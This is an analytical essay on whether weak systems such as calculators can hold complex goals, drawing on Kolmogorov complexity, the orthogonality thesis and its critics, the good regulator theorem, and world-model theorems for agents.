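The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov was one of the inventors of a standard way to measure the length of a description. Choose a computer U that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A million sevens in a row have low complexity, because a short program with a loop can print them. A million rolls of a fair ten-sided die almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results will print it. The first million digits of pi have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them, even though they look as disorderly as the die rolls.

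Conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program when the computer already has some other information y:

K(x | y) = min { length(p) : U(p, y) = x }

A telephone directory has high complexity, but its conditional complexity given another copy is close to zero, because a program only has to reproduce that copy.

A goal is not a string of digits, but one can treat it as a rule that gives each outcome a score, and ask how short a program for the rule could be. Joining the encoding to its interpreter makes one such program, so

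K(rule) ≤ length(g) + K(I) + a small constant

K(rule | I) ≤ length(g) + a small constant

The 192 bits of "maximise human happiness" limit K(rule | I), the complexity of the goal for a system that already has the interpreter, but they put no useful limit on K(rule), because K(I) might be enormous. With the right interpreter, far fewer bits would be enough. If an engineer built a machine that contained complete rules for two goals and a switch to choose between them, a single bit would encode each goal, however complicated the rules were.

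It may look as if a well-known theorem removes this dependence on the interpreter. The invariance theorem compares any two general-purpose computers, U and V:

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

Here c is the length of a program that makes U imitate V, and it is the same for every x. If x is long enough, c hardly matters, so mathematicians can often talk about the complexity of a string without saying which computer they mean. But "maximise human happiness" is a very short string, so c can't be ignored here. If V already responds to English sentences as a person would, c includes everything U needs to do the same.

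A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, can often tell from a written description whether somebody is happy. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 16 billion bits, more than 80 million times as much as the sentence. A much smaller interpreter might do equally well. Nobody has a general method for finding the smallest one, because no program can compute K(x) for every x. The size of any known interpreter is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest.

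Kolmogorov complexity also does not account for running time. A fairly short program might simulate a universe until people appeared in it, and so provide plenty of information about people, but no physical machine could run it for long enough. A weak system needs an interpreter that it can store and run. Armstrong allowed for both problems in the published version of *General purpose intelligence*. He excluded goals so complex that describing them would take five planets' worth of material, or that an agent would need twenty years to check what its goal was.

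### Four goals with labels of the same length

Four very different goals can have labels of exactly 24 characters, so the length of a label reveals little about the goal. One such label is "compute the digits of pi". A program of a few hundred characters is enough both to interpret this goal and to pursue it, because the usual way to check a digit is to calculate it. A programmable calculator can therefore hold the goal and pursue it well for a while. Nothing of fixed size can succeed forever, because a machine with a limited number of internal states and no outside input must eventually repeat itself or stop, and the digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern.

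"Maximise paperclip count" looks similar but needs a larger interpreter. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of AI safety, describes aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how many paperclips a policy would produce, or finding a policy that produced a lot. This is good evidence that humans can manage the search, but it doesn't show that the interpreter is small, because the people in the scenario already know what a paperclip is.

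A commenter on Armstrong's draft of *General purpose intelligence* explained that the physical world consists of particles, and nothing in it is labelled as a paperclip. Somebody has to specify how to convert the state of the world into a number of paperclips, and the conversion has to give the same number when the same thousand paperclips are rearranged in a box.

How hard it is to count paperclips depends on where they are. Factories sometimes count small parts by weighing a full box and dividing by the weight of one part. A calculator attached to a scale could do this, so the interpreter can be tiny if only paperclips ever go into the box. If somebody puts nails in the box, the calculator will count them as paperclips. An interpreter that could handle nails, photographs of paperclips and half-bent bits of wire would need much more capacity.

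More computing power doesn't automatically supply this kind of interpreter. AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Armstrong's draft claimed that AIXI would work with any utility function. A commenter objected that AIXI can only maximise a reward that arrives through its senses, because it has no fixed way of describing the world outside them. Armstrong accepted the correction, and the published paper describes AIXI as the best of the agents that maximise a reward signal. Arbital similarly notes that AIXI-tl, a version with limits on time and program length, would be hard to adapt to the goal of making diamonds. AIXI therefore has vast powers of search but no interpreter for diamonds, which makes it almost the opposite of a calculator on a scale.

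Arbital's example of an "exceptionally intractable" goal is to make the SHA512 hash of a digital record of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA512 turns any file into a 512-bit number, and a tiny change to the file changes the number unpredictably. The full description of the goal takes over a hundred characters, but "zero the universe's hash" is enough for a reader who already knows which hash and which record the label refers to.

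The difficulty of this goal is easiest to see with an ordinary file in place of the universe. The machine then has to find any file whose hash is zero. A cheap chip can compute the hash, so the interpreter is small. But as far as anyone knows, no search method is better than trying one file after another, and each file has about a 1 in 2^512, or 1 in 10^154, chance of being right. At a billion files a second, a machine could try only about 3 × 10^26 files in ten billion years. The original goal is even harder, because nobody can obtain the record of the universe.

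A very weak machine could still hold the goal about files. It could generate files, check each one and stop if it found the right one. A brilliant machine would do hardly any better. This counts against the idea that a weak system can hold only goals that are easy to achieve.

"Maximise human happiness" has the largest interpreter of the four. "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, helps explain why, because it removes the problem of search. Yudkowsky describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine and resets time until a specified kind of outcome happens. The device needs no plans and no intelligence. Its user wants to save his elderly mother from a burning building. He identifies her with a photograph and sets the device to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building.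 The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her body high into the air.

The user could add that she must be alive, but the wish would still allow outcomes in which she is terribly injured. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality. That may be too strong, but the rescue involves only one woman, one building and a few minutes, while an interpreter for human happiness would have to score outcomes for everybody. It would have to decide, for example, whether people on a pleasant drug count as happy and whether one person's misery outweighs several other people's pleasure.

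| Label (24 characters each) | What judging outcomes requires | What finding actions requires |
|---|---|---|
| "compute the digits of pi" | A program of a few hundred characters | The same program, and memory that grows with the number of digits |
| "maximise paperclip count" | A scale in a tidy factory, but a good object recogniser elsewhere | Ordinary human planning, up to a large scale |
| "zero the universe's hash" | A short program and a record of the universe that nobody can obtain | Nothing known is better than blind trial |
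| "maximise human happiness" | Much of what people know about human lives | Planning across almost every area of life |

The Outcome Pump is a powerful device, though, which limits how far the example applies to calculators. Its user had to worry about the gas main because the device could make it explode. Yudkowsky treated genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent as a separate case. A machine that can only choose which of ten digits to display needs only an interpreter that ranks those digits, and if its owner wants correct answers, the adding circuit already ranks them.

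### The argument for a ceiling

Many people think there must be a limit on how complex a weak system's goals can be. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system that holds a goal has to represent it.
2. Representing a goal takes capacity, and a more complex goal takes more.
3. A weak system has little capacity.
4. So a weak system can hold only simple goals.

"Represent" could mean storing an encoding of the goal, or it could mean having an interpreter for it.

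On the storage reading, the argument is sound but rules out few goals that anyone cares about. A memory of n bits has 2^n states, so it can distinguish at most 2^n goals. Suppose a goal is a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, without ties. There are 46! ways to rank 46 outcomes, slightly fewer than 2^192, so 192 bits are enough to record any one of them. They aren't enough for every ranking of 47 outcomes. The world has far more than 47 possible outcomes, so almost all rankings are too complex for the calculator to store. A commenter on Armstrong's draft made the same point about infinitely many outcomes, where any language can express only a vanishingly small minority of the possible goals.

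But nearly all of those rankings are disorderly lists that nobody would want to pursue. The goals people discuss have short labels, so the storage limit does not prevent the calculator from having the goal of maximising human happiness.

The argument excludes much more on the interpreter reading. An interpreter that could recognise happiness across the full range of human lives would not fit into a pocket calculator, unless there is an extremely short way to write one. If a system needs such an interpreter to hold the goal, the calculator can't hold it, however an engineer connects its text memory to its circuits.

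The weak point is now the first premise. A system may not need an interpreter for every possible outcome to hold a goal, since people don't have one. Most people who want others to be happy have no settled view on whether a simulated person could be happy, or on how to compare a short ecstatic life with a long contented one. If these gaps don't prevent people from having the goal, it is hard to say how large the gaps must be before a system doesn't have it.

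An interpreter could also be outside the system. The calculator's owner could press a key whenever she felt happy, so that the machine only had to count the presses. Using her judgement this way would take almost no memory. But the machine would also count accidental presses, which suggests that its goal concerns keys rather than happiness.

The remaining difficulty is that capacity and intelligence are different things. Armstrong's draft describes an AI with two parts, one of which threatens to punish the other unless it pursues some goal. He compares the threatening part to someone holding a gun to another person's head, and remarks that it need not be particularly intelligent because it only has to establish whether its goals are being met. He is right that this part never has to plan. But if the goal is human happiness, it has to contain the interpreter, and may be the largest component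 of the machine. Armstrong accordingly summarizes the method more cautiously, as a way to produce an AI with any easily checkable goal.

A network that rates photographs for signs of happiness is another example. It might have billions of parameters but no ability to plan. A machine that used the network to choose between two birthday cards might be very unintelligent in Bostrom's sense and still have a fairly complex goal. The ceiling on goal complexity applies much more clearly to small systems than to unintelligent ones, although some systems, such as pocket calculators, are both.

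### Cannon's semi-orthogonality hypothesis

In *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (2012), the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon objected to Bostrom's description of such limits as weak. If a simple agent can't have a complex purpose, then innumerable purposes are beyond any given agent's capacity, and he thought this made the constraint strong. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), Cannon compared the wording of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with that of Bostrom's earlier paper. Bostrom no longer called the constraints weak, but described them as qualifications that one could add. Cannon welcomed the change but argued that, strictly speaking, the qualifications defeat the thesis rather than merely obscure it.

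Cannon is right that the thesis is false if it covers every possible pairing. But the number of goals a constraint excludes is a poor measure of its strength. By that measure, even a superintelligent machine is strongly constrained, because its memory is finite and innumerable goals are too complex to fit in it. It matters more whether the constraint excludes goals that somebody might want to give a machine, and at what level of ability it stops excluding them.

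In *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, Cannon (2015) proposed replacing Bostrom's thesis with the claim that a simple intelligence can have only simple goals, while a complex intelligence can have simple or complex ones. On Bostrom's graph, the possible combinations would then form one triangle and the impossible ones another. Cannon describes the triangles as equal, but the argument doesn't establish this, since their sizes depend on how one measures complexity and intelligence. The basic shape is plausible, though, because many more goals are within reach of a large mind than of a small one.

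Cannon added that a system could be complex enough for a goal and still be unable to have it. Human intelligence is generally more complex than a butterfly's, but people may lack the anatomy for some of the goals that butterflies have. One can imagine a superintelligent being able to have the goal of turning itself into a butterfly, but it is harder to imagine an ordinary dog with that goal. So some combinations within the triangle of possible ones may also be impossible.

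One problem with the hypothesis is that Cannon presented its main claim as true by definition. The claim is that a simple intelligence can't have a goal that exceeds its anatomical capacity, which includes its capacity to sense, store, process and act on the world. If a goal counts as too complex whenever a system lacks the capacity for it, then simple systems trivially can't have complex goals. To learn anything about calculators, one would need a measure of the goal's complexity that doesn't depend on what the calculator can do, such as the size of the smallest adequate interpreter.

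The list of capacities also conflates holding a goal with achieving it. A machine can have the goal of finding a file with a zero hash despite having no realistic chance of success, and a person with no hands can want to play the piano. If Cannon dropped the ability to act from the list and kept the ability to recognise success, the hypothesis would be close to the interpreter version of the argument for a ceiling, and would be true or false for the same reasons.

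### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor suggests that weak agents may represent complex goals badly, as part of a broader argument against Arbital's strong form of the orthogonality thesis. According to the weak form, for every tractable goal there is a possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or especially complicated, and the only difficulty in pursuing the goal is finding actions that achieve it.

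Taylor interprets the strong form in terms of code. If it is true, the length of an agent's code should be approximately the length of the code for its intelligence, plus the length of the code for its goal, plus a constant:

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + c

She objects that values can reuse parts of a mind's architecture, and that this gives them a shorter description. In terms of conditional complexity, the correct formula is closer to

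K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal | intelligence)

"Maximise human happiness" probably seems simple to people because they already understand what it means. A mind that understands people and English may need only a couple of hundred extra bits to specify the goal. A calculator that has only an adding circuit would need that understanding specified as well. Intelligence allows a system to have complex goals and also reduces the information needed to add some of them.

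It is less clear that this refutes the strong form. Although some combinations need less code, this does not add to the code the others need. An intelligent agent whose goal has nothing to do with its existing concepts would still need no more code than Taylor's first formula allows. If agents with shorter code are easier to produce, her argument is more persuasive about which combinations are likely to arise than about which are possible.

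Taylor also argues that an agent of low intelligence will probably have preferences that are far from consistent. An ideal agent would have consistent preferences and choose whatever had the highest expected utility, but nobody can compute this exactly in a complicated environment, so real agents have to use shortcuts. A weak agent might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and keep paying a little to swap one drink for the next. Taylor thinks it is awkward to combine low intelligence with an ideal agent's orderly preferences, and equally awkward to combine high intelligence with chaotic ones.

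If she is right, the difficult word in the calculator's memory may be "maximise" rather than "happiness". Even a paperclip maximiser would have to compare every available plan consistently, which a weak system can't do. A defender of the thesis could answer that a system can have a goal without having consistent preferences. A chess beginner's preferences between moves may be circular, but she still wants to win. This answer works if her choices generally favour some stable outcome. The worse she is at judging positions, the less evidence there will be that they do.

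Taylor calls her view the obliqueness thesis. As agents become more intelligent, their values tend to change, but they don't all converge on the same values. On a graph, the relation between intelligence and values is neither a right angle nor a single diagonal line along which both increase together. Taylor guesses that the truth is about three degrees from the diagonal, but says it is unclear what this number measures. Her case rests mostly on what happens to intelligent agents. It supports only a modest claim about weak ones, that some goals may exist in them only in a poor or muddled form.

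### Making an agent stupider

Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis only for high-intelligence agents. He claimed that they can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. He thought he could leave out lower levels of intelligence because an agent can always be made stupider or less efficient. If an intelligent agent could have a given goal, a whole range of less intelligent agents could then have it too.

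Whether an agent keeps its goal when it is made less intelligent depends on how this is done. If a chess program that looks six moves ahead is limited to one, it will play much worse, but it will score positions exactly as before and its goal will still be to win. Similarly, suppose a very intelligent machine has the goal of maximising human happiness and normally compares a million plans before acting. If an engineer limits it to ten plans, it may overlook the best ones, but its goal will stay the same.

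The engineer could instead shrink the machine by deleting what it knows about people. It might lose its understanding of grief, then its knowledge that different people enjoy different things, and then everything about happiness except that happy people smile. It would then presumably try to produce smiles. If the engineer also deleted its ability to detect smiles, the words "maximise human happiness" would remain in memory, but the machine could use them no better than the calculator can. By the end it would clearly have lost its original goal, though perhaps not at any exact moment.

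Armstrong's own draft contains a similar case. He suggested that one could create AIs with new goals by adding noise to existing ones, flipping a few bits and introducing bugs, and he expected this to lower the AI's intelligence somewhat. So at least one way of making an agent less intelligent also changes its goals, and the existence of an intelligent agent with a given goal does not guarantee that an agent with the same goal can exist at every lower level of intelligence.

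His informal test for having a goal supports the same conclusion. He wrote that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, it might end up making ice cream in any circumstances. A slightly stupider agent would still make ice cream from most starting positions. One stupid enough to fail from nearly all of them would no longer pass the test, even if its code for wanting ice cream were intact.

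But an engineer could make an agent very stupid without touching its interpreter. The happiness machine could stay at full size but make only one considered decision a year and act at random the rest of the time. Armstrong defines intelligence as how effectively an agent achieves its goals, and by that standard the machine would have very little, because it would be hopeless at achieving almost anything. It could still tell good outcomes from bad ones and would occasionally act on the difference. Armstrong's remark is therefore defensible if "stupider" means less effective, but it fails if the agent also has to fit into a calculator.

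### Which versions of the thesis survive

Arbital's version is about the existence of arbitrarily intelligent agents, so the ceiling doesn't contradict it either. Armstrong excluded goals that are too complex to describe or check, whereas Arbital's claim is that agents are as tractable as their goals, which makes an exception for goals that are too hard to achieve. Arbital's example of a contradictory goal is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Armstrong thought even a logically impossible goal, such as disproving a basic law of classical logic, was a perfectly good goal for an intelligent agent to have, though he didn't expect the agent to succeed.

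Bostrom's wording, "more or less any level of intelligence", may allow an exception for low levels. One commenter on Arbital's article pointed out that the phrase could exclude the very highest levels, but thought from Bostrom's other writing that he meant to exclude only low ones. If so, a calculator that can't hold a complex goal isn't a counterexample to the thesis, but it's unclear how intelligent a system must be for the thesis to apply.

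Another of Armstrong's commenters proposed conceding that some goals are too complex for some less intelligent agents, and defending only what the commenter called upscalability. This is the claim that if some agent could have a particular goal, a much more intelligent agent could have it too.

The proposal fits the chess program well. Armstrong quoted the question of how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry, and Paul Crowley later said the question was his. Nobody has seen a chess program start doing this as it improved, and it is hard to see why the next improvement would change that. Upscalability also has an advantage over Armstrong's version because it starts from agents known to be possible. Some humans want to maximise human happiness, so a much more intelligent agent could want the same thing.

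Upscalability still needs some of Armstrong's exceptions, such as the one for agents that want to be stupid. The thesis also doesn't imply that an agent will keep its goal as it becomes more intelligent. The same commenter considered the possibility that an intelligent agent with a bad goal would be unstable, so that any small drift in its values would carry it towards the right goal. The commenter thought that, in that case, a dangerous AI could arise only if somebody deliberately tried to make one, not through bugs or ignorance.

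The best-known arguments about AI risk need orthogonality to hold only in the upper part of the graph, where systems are highly capable. Arbital gives two reasons for caring about orthogonality: it is possible to build a nice AI, and if people make a mistake in trying to build one, it will not automatically decide to be nice. Neither reason depends on which goals a system as weak as a calculator can have. The commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* asked only for one possible artificial general intelligence per goal, and that version of the thesis suits these arguments.

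Some predictions about risk depend on which goals highly intelligent systems are likely to have, not just which are possible. Armstrong made a still weaker claim, that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals extremely little. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that he probably meant that very few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but that readers could easily take him to mean that all combinations are about equally likely. Someone who predicts that a future AI will have harmful goals needs evidence about which combinations are likely, and showing that a weak machine could hold the same goals would not provide it.

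The limit on goal complexity in weak systems matters when an argument follows a single system from weak to strong. Suppose a simple machine starts with the goal of producing smiles and still has only that goal after becoming much more intelligent. This requires a weak system to hold a crude goal, which the limit allows. A designer who hopes to prevent this outcome by giving the machine the goal of human happiness at the start needs a weak system to hold a complex goal. At that stage, the machine may have room for the words and a smile detector, but not for anything that could tell a happy person from someone smiling for a photograph.

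## How much understanding the pursuit of a goal requires

A smile detector can detect that somebody is smiling, but predicting what would make somebody smile requires a world model. Arbital treats the pursuit of a goal as mostly this kind of prediction. On its view, one can build a paperclip maximiser entirely out of factual questions, such as how many paperclips an action would produce, without any question about what is good. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought prediction much less important. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps sensing and reacting doesn't need an internal description of the world.

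If pursuit always requires prediction, a system that can't predict anything can't pursue any goal, however simple. Attempts to prove something like this go back to 1970.

### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that making a good regulator requires making a model of whatever it regulates. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, although people still disagree about whether it proves what its title claims.

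In the theorem, S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response and Z is the outcome that they jointly produce. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

H(Z) = − Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Suppose the weather cools a greenhouse by one degree, leaves it alone or warms it by one degree, each a third of the time. If the regulator does nothing, there are three equally likely temperatures and the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it always cancels the weather's effect, the temperature is always the same and the entropy is zero.

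The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response to a cold night and sometimes another, and the two lead to different temperatures.
2. It could instead always give the response that leads to the more common temperature. This would make the outcomes less varied and reduce the entropy.
3. An optimal regulator's entropy can't go any lower. So all the responses it ever gives to the same state must lead to the same outcome.
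4. If several responses lead to the same outcome, a designer can keep one of them and discard the rest.
5. The simplest optimal regulator therefore gives exactly one response to each state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping h". They conceded that regulators that are not models might do just as well, but described them as unnecessarily complex.

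The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The function h can assign the same response to every state. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees by itself, a brick is an optimal regulator of the cellar and therefore counts as a model of it. Optimality also depends only on how steady the outcome is, so a regulator that kept the greenhouse at exactly 60 degrees and killed every plant would be optimal.

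John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out another problem with the proof, which assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly and so has nothing to reconstruct. Wentworth showed that if the regulator has to infer the state from other evidence, the simplest optimal one behaves as if it first worked out how likely each state was and then chose a response. But a system can behave this way without working out any probabilities. If somebody else rings a bell at high water, a lock-keeper who opens the gates whenever it rings may act exactly like one who calculates the tides. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly objects that the theorem's definition of a model covers systems that don't use one.

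### Preparing for an unknown task

In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator first sees some evidence X and stores a summary of it, M. Later it receives Y, which determines the task, and it has to choose a response using only M and Y. To save storage, M should contain as little information as possible without making any decision worse.

Suppose a woman looks at the evening sky and writes herself a note. By morning she has forgotten the sky, and somebody offers her a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. One kind of sky means a 30 per cent chance of rain and another means 40 per cent. If the ticket always costs 50p, she should refuse it in both cases, so her note doesn't have to record which sky she saw. If it might cost 35p, she should buy it only after the second sky, so the note must record which one she saw. If it might cost any amount, the note must record the probability of rain. The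 shortest note that works leaves out everything else, including the colour of the clouds.

Wentworth's proof generalises this. If two pieces of evidence justify the same probabilities for the system's state, the best decisions are the same, so the smallest summary won't distinguish them. If they justify different probabilities, and the best decision for at least one possible task differs as a result, the summary must distinguish them. M is therefore equivalent to P(S | X), the probability of each state given the evidence.

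This is a model in the ordinary sense, but the regulator needs it only because its task isn't known in advance. A woman who always pays 50p needs only one bit of information: whether rain is more likely than not. A machine with one fixed goal may also need much less than a full model. M also describes only what is probably true, not how an action would change it.

### Coping with many environments

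Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must know if it has one objective but its environment can change in many ways. They model the environment as a set of variables connected by cause and effect. An experimenter can fix a variable at some value, alter it according to a rule, or choose at random between several such interventions. She tells the agent what she has done, and it must decide well without practice in the new conditions.

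The result depends on two main assumptions about the task. First, the agent's decision must not affect the facts that determine its score, which is usually true of predicting the weather but not of playing chess. Second, there must be no single way of deciding that is best in every environment, since an agent that used it could succeed without learning anything about environments.

Suppose an agent earns a pound for correctly guessing whether a lamp in the next room is lit. The lamp has a faulty switch that works 80 per cent of the time. The experimenter announces that she will press the switch with probability q and otherwise force the lamp to stay off. The probability that the lamp is lit is then 0.8q, and a perfect agent guesses "lit" once this exceeds one half, which happens when q passes 0.625. An observer who knows only the rules of the game can work out how reliable the switch is by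 noting the value of q at which the agent's guess changes and calculating 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

The observer can use similar games to find the lamp's chance of being lit when the experimenter leaves the switch off. If the two chances differ, the switch affects the lamp. Richens and Everitt proved that by repeating this procedure with other variables, an observer can recover all the causes of the agent's score, including those the agent can't see, and how they affect each other. There are rare exceptions, such as a variable that makes the score more erratic but leaves its average unchanged.

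Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also considered agents whose average score falls short of the best possible by up to δ. The observer then recovers an approximate causal model. For small δ, the limit on the model's errors grows in proportion to δ, and the model may omit weak causal connections.

Richens and Everitt concluded that an agent can't have robust control without "understanding", in the sense of having learned a causal model. Robustness here is very demanding, because the agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that her previous patients hadn't. To go on judging risks well, she needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A doctor who never left her old ward might do perfectly well by remembering which symptoms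 went with which risks. The theorem doesn't cover tasks in which actions change the environment, though Richens and Everitt expected that it could.

### Coping with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) allowed actions to change the environment, but kept its workings fixed and varied the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The agent has at least two possible actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action has a fixed probability p of leading from one given state to another, and a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

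A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The agent receives the goal as an input. For every such goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any agent could achieve. Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, but nothing about its design or training. They proved that an observer can use its choices to calculate an estimate p̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

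|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot can press the faulty lamp switch itself, and the lamp goes off again after each attempt. The observer gives it the goal of either pressing a green button and then lighting the lamp at most k times in ten attempts, or pressing a red button and then lighting it more than k times. The robot has to make the attempts either way, so it can improve its chances only by choosing the right button.

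If the switch works 80 per cent of the time, the probability of more than seven successes in ten attempts is 0.68, so a perfect robot presses red when k is 7. The probability of more than eight is 0.38, so it presses green when k is 8. The observer raises k from zero and sees the robot change from red to green at 8, which suggests that the switch works about 8 times in 10. A less capable robot, with δ = 0.5, might change at 8 or 9, but if it changed anywhere else, its chance of success would be less than half of the best possible. More attempts give a more accurate estimate. A goal with ten attempts has 21 steps, two for each attempt and one for pressing the button.

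For p = 0.8, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Steps in the longest goal | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.018 |

An agent that has even a tenth of the best possible chance of achieving goals with ten thousand steps must have a very accurate model, though the model can omit very rare events.

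Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover them, but the method still worked fairly well. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. These agents had explicit world models, which the method had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a model from behaviour, but not that agents built without a model will develop one.

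*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state of the environment. It also reduces the range of goals they must be good at.

The result is different for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Suppose a machine has two buttons that are equally likely to light a lamp. Pressing the left one is optimal whether that probability is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, and it is also optimal if the left button is more likely to work. An observer who sees the machine press left can therefore infer only that the left button is no worse than the right. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about any of the probabilities, and concluded that it doesn't need a world model.

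The calculator with an added circuit is close to this case. It shows correct digits under "maximise" and wrong ones under "minimise". Both of its possible goals are about how its owner reacts to the next digit, but neither requires it to predict anything.

### One goal in one environment

Richens and Everitt considered one objective in many environments, and Richens and colleagues considered many goals in one environment. Neither theorem covers a system with one goal in one environment. No theorem could show that all such systems need a model, because a lift that only ever has to reach the ground floor will always succeed by following the rule "go down". It would behave the same way whatever was on the other floors.

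Human happiness is a single goal, but hardly any fixed rule would promote it for long, because people move house, fall ill and get bored. A machine that promoted happiness well through every such change would be robust in roughly Richens and Everitt's sense, and it would probably need to know what makes people happy. It would need that knowledge to succeed in a wide range of conditions, however, and a machine with the same goal that succeeded only in one house, on one day of the week, might need to know almost nothing.

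### Thermostats, wasps and tables

A thermostat with a fixed setting is almost as simple as the lift. Conant and Ashby distinguished regulators that respond to errors from those that respond to the causes of errors. A cow has both kinds. If its blood cools, its brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat, but normally its skin detects cold air and the cow starts warming itself before its blood cools. A thermostat that senses only the room's temperature can respond only after that temperature has moved away from the setting. It can therefore never keep the temperature perfectly constant, but it keeps it close enough for most people without any information about the weather, the walls or the price of gas.

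The digger wasp *Sphex* is a more famous example. The wasp paralyses a cricket to feed its young, drags it to the entrance of a burrow and goes inside alone, apparently to inspect the burrow. Then it comes out and pulls the cricket in. According to the story, if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and will do this dozens of times. Philosophers have often used the story to show that behaviour can look intelligent and be completely mechanical.

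The philosopher Fred Keijzer examined the history of this anecdote in *The Sphex Story* (2013) and found that people kept repeating it with little attention to the evidence. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre, whose observations are the main source, saw a wasp repeat the routine about forty times. But when he tried the experiment on another colony, the wasps gave up the inspection after two or three interruptions and dragged the cricket straight in. So the story is poor evidence that real wasps are rigid.

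A completely rigid wasp is still possible, and it would feed its young perfectly well if nobody interfered. It would fail if somebody moved the cricket, as Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests, because a system without a good causal model must do badly after some interventions. It also couldn't check whether it had succeeded, since a mother wasp seals the burrow, leaves, and usually dies before her young emerge. If her goal is to have surviving young, she achieves it without either part of understanding. It may be more accurate to say that her goal is a burrow with a cricket in it, which she can detect.

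The most extreme case is a machine that looks up every action in a table. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a computer that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the computer finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and replies with its next line. It could talk as well as a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster.

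A table could also pursue a goal. Suppose that at each of ten steps, a machine reads ten yes-or-no sensors and then acts. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible readings at each step, and so 2^100 complete histories, or about 1.3 × 10^30. The table also needs entries for incomplete histories, because the machine has to act before the end, but these add only about 0.1 per cent. If each entry takes up one bit, the table would fill about 160 quadrillion one-terabyte drives, which is more than any weak machine could store.

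The table can be much smaller if the probability of each next reading depends only on the current reading and the machine's action. For a goal about the final reading, the table then needs one entry for each reading at each step, or 10,240 in total. With two possible actions, a world model is far larger, because it needs a probability for every combination of reading, action and next reading, which is 2 × 1,024 × 1,024, or about 2.1 million. But every new goal needs a new table, while a machine that can plan can use the same model for all of them. Once there are more than about 200 goals, the tables together have more entries than the model.

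Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to tables too. If a table met their conditions for the lamp goals, it would contain an entry for pressing red when k is 7 and another for pressing green when k is 8. An observer could infer the switch's reliability from these entries, but the machine would never use that number. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that an agent's choices encode a world model, but not that the agent plans with it.

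### Whether the maker understands instead

A natural reply is that all of these systems depend on their designers' understanding to succeed. The heating engineer knew what heaters do. Block himself said that any intelligence his machine showed belonged to its programmers. On this view, a weak system's ability to pursue a goal always comes from someone else.

This is convincing for large tables. Nobody could fill in 10^30 entries by trial and error, since trying a billion histories a second would take about 40 trillion years. Whoever filled it in would need general knowledge of how the machine's environment worked, and would probably use a world model to calculate the entries.

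It is less convincing for the wasp, because natural selection doesn't understand anything. Wasps with slightly different routines left different numbers of young, and the more successful routines became more common. No wasp, person or process ever had to predict what a wasp's action would lead to, even if the routine could be said to contain information about burrows and crickets. For a short enough routine, trial and error can replace understanding altogether.

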